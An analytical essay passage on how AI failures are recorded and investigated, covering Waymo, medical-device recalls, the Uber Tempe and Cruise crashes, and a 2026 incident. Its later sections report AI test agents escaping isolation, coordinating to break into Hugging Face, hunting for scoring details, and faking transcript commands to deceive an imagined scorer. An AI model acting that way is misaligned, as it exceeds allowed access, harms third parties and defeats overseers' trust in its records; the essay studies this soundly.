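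At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an automated car that stopped for a bus in January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this mistake too.

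In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had fixed the defect. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after the update was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

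Recalls can also show which kinds of product tend to fail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration to the agency's recall records. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This share may be high partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

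Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or patient data. Such a test could plausibly have revealed some of the faults before sale, but the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, so more users encounter each fault, and they may have more staff to handle complaints. If they also validated their devices less often, recalls would be more common among devices without validation even if validation prevented no recalls.

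The study also does not account for how much each device is used. A device that reads a million scans a year has far more chances to fail than one that reads a thousand, but each counts as one device. Researchers could test whether validation prevents recalls by comparing validated and unvalidated devices of the same type with similar sales, or by tracking recalls if the regulator starts to require validation for one type but not another.

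### Failures that nobody counts

A failure is recorded only if somebody notices it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. In a district without them, the same violations might have appeared only in Waymo's own monitoring, which did catch the first known case. The sepsis study counted patients as not having sepsis if both the model and the doctors missed it and the patients never received antibiotics, which made the alert look more sensitive than it was. The airline will also miss some of its agent's errors, because some customers who are wrongly refused a refund will not complain. It could estimate how many by having staff recheck a random sample of refusals.

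A failure rate also does not show why the failures happened. The car that misjudged whether it was blocking a bus and the car that received a wrong answer from a remote assistant each added one violation to the total in Austin. Correcting the software's predictions would not prevent the second kind of failure. Investigators had to reconstruct what happened in each case to tell the two apart.

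## What accident investigations found

Unlike a failure rate, an accident investigation can show what went wrong, in what order, and which change, such as a better detector or an independent brake, would have prevented the harm.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee (the operator) sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data, video and the operator's phone records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

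| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | The laser scanner detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2–2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object, and the prediction between standing still and driving along the next lane |
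| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; the system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | An alarm sounds and the system starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator turns the steering wheel |

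The system detected the woman early enough but never predicted where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's type. Each time it reclassified her, it therefore treated her as a new object with no known movement, although she was walking across the road the whole time. The system also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and their training covered such encounters.

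Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system therefore waited one second without warning the operator. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision completely.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency.

| Braking from that moment | Approximate speed at impact |
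|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, but Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up | Just over 30 mph |
| No delay, and the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | Just over 20 mph |
| The full braking that the road allowed | 0–15 mph, depending on how fast the brakes responded |

Removing only the delay would have helped fairly little, because the braking would still have built up slowly.

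The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, also found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed significantly.

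The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

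### Which property failed in Tempe?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It did not sort the causes by these properties, and several would fit under more than one.

| Step | Property | Why this is disputable |
|---|---|---|
| The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Performance | The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing there, so the fault was partly in the specification |
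| It discarded her earlier positions | Dependability, because one wrong label spoiled the prediction too | Predicting paths is itself part of performance |
| It delayed and limited the braking | Dependability | Engineers added the delay because of false alarms, which are a performance problem |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking | Dependability | Running both systems without changes could have caused new faults |
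| The operator got no warning when the delay began | Transparency | She was looking at her phone and might not have reacted in time |
| She was not watching the road | Dependability of the car and operator together | One could treat this as misconduct and not as a property of the system |
| Supervisors rarely checked the recordings | Transparency within the company | The information was available, so the failure was arguably one of management |

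The case for dependability is the strongest, because an independent brake could have prevented the death even with the same classification errors and the same distracted operator. Better performance could also have prevented it. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car stopped in time. However, Uber ran this test itself, and its engineers already knew about the crash.

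Better performance can also make supervision worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people are less likely to notice a failure when a system rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and experiments on overreliance give little reason to expect that she would stay alert on her own.

Uber's earlier crash record showed little sign of any of this. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

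### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had tracked the pedestrian accurately before the other car hit her. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later errors: the taxi failed to locate her, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

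Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a taxi standing in traffic is a hazard, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the taxi. Misreading the collision was a performance failure. The decision to move is better classed as a dependability failure, because the taxi had tracked a pedestrian directly ahead and then lost her. A rule to stay still after any collision until the taxi could locate everyone nearby would have prevented the dragging, even with all three errors. It would also leave taxis blocking traffic after harmless bumps, so an engineer could defend the original design as a compromise.

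### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise had a 45-second video that showed its taxi dragging the woman. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), the company said it tried to send regulators the whole video, but they received only part of it because of internet problems. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that reviewed the events, criticised Cruise for relying on a video to inform regulators. If an employee had told them about the dragging, they would have known about it despite the connection problems.

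With the dragging omitted, regulators would have seen only a collision that the taxi could hardly have avoided, because the woman was thrown in front of it. They would have had no reason to ask whether Cruise's other taxis might also drive on with a person underneath.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise then stopped its operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries.

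Cruise said it had corrected the software, so the technical fault was probably much easier to fix than the company's relationship with its regulators. But Cruise's silence about the dragging may not fully explain the suspension. Smart Cities Dive notes that people had complained about stranded and erratic Cruise taxis since summer 2022, and regulators might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone even if they had been fully informed.

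Cruise released Quinn Emanuel's report in January 2024, after a judge ordered the company to attach it to a filing with California's utilities commission. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for the study of technology and law, noted that Exponent's analysis in the report is heavily redacted. Outsiders therefore know what the three errors were but cannot fully check how they arose.

### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in

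In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents running on these models from the internet and from each other, but the agents got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.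 The investigators linked messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and worked out which agents had started each project and which had joined it. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't use them to tell how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, regardless of what they did there. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Based on this check, METR estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

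### Why did the agents do it?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to their test. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn more about this scorer from Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

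An agent looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scorer might download the same files, so Hugging Face's logs would probably look much the same in either case. The agents' reasoning could show which they were looking for. It also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

OpenAI's report still says that agents expected to find solutions at Hugging Face. The two accounts can both be true if different agents had different reasons and METR describes only the main one. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has them, while removing impossible tasks might have stopped many agents from looking for ways to cheat.

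### How sure could the investigators be?

Written reasoning can omit what influenced a model, so it does not prove motive. In this case, however, it may have been more reliable than the record of actions. The agents aimed to deceive the scorer they imagined, and some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found such fakes in about 7% of transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

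The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

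OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The investigators could not question the research model, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The account of the agents' motives is therefore more tentative than the finding that they coordinated the attack, which is well supported.

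### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's report covers earlier events that were outside METR's investigation. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test but decided not to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI took the service offline and paused some tests. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before agents started the new message board.

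Some employees had seen agents exchanging messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of this. Transparency within the company or stronger isolation, which is a matter of dependability, could therefore have interrupted the sequence of events. Better performance would not have helped, because the agents' skill made the break-in possible.

### Who could read the records

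| | Tempe | Cruise | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Sensor data, classifications and plans, video, phone records | Vehicle data and a 45-second video | Messages, transcripts with written reasoning, server logs |
| Who could examine them | A federal agency, which published its findings and many supporting documents | Firms hired by the company; regulators at first received only part of the video | The company, and three outside researchers for six days |
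| What remained unexplained | Why the classification kept changing, and why the woman did not avoid the car | The details behind the redactions | How the behaviour arose in training, and why many agents suddenly stopped on 12 July |

The Tempe log is the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour in these three cases. It recorded the labels and predicted paths that the car's planning software used, so investigators did not have to ask whether the explanation was faithful. But it did not show why the system chose each label, and engineers would have to replay the recorded sensor data to find out. A car controlled by a single network from camera to steering might have no such labels to record.

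Several independent records are also better than one. The car's tablet log and the streaming records contradicted the operator's statement that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. Investigators who visited the site at night found that a person could see much further than the car's video suggests. The video does not show the woman who was hit until about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable.

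### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Three cases cannot show how often each property fails. They became well known because somebody died, a company hid an important fact, or hundreds of agents attacked another firm. Failures that protective systems stopped without publicity are missing, so these cases probably make such systems look less effective than they are.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but to judge fairly whether the alarm of 27 June should have stopped the test, one would need to know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. Uber's one-second delay is similarly hard to judge because nobody has published how many needless emergency stops it prevented. The NTSB accepted that the delay might be reasonable from a technical point of view.

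The operator's phone use shows why investigators also need to study trips without accidents. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Since it rarely checked the recordings, there were probably more, and nearly all of those trips ended safely. Uber could have estimated the risk before anyone died by reviewing a random sample of ordinary trips to see how often operators looked away and how often they needed to intervene at those moments.
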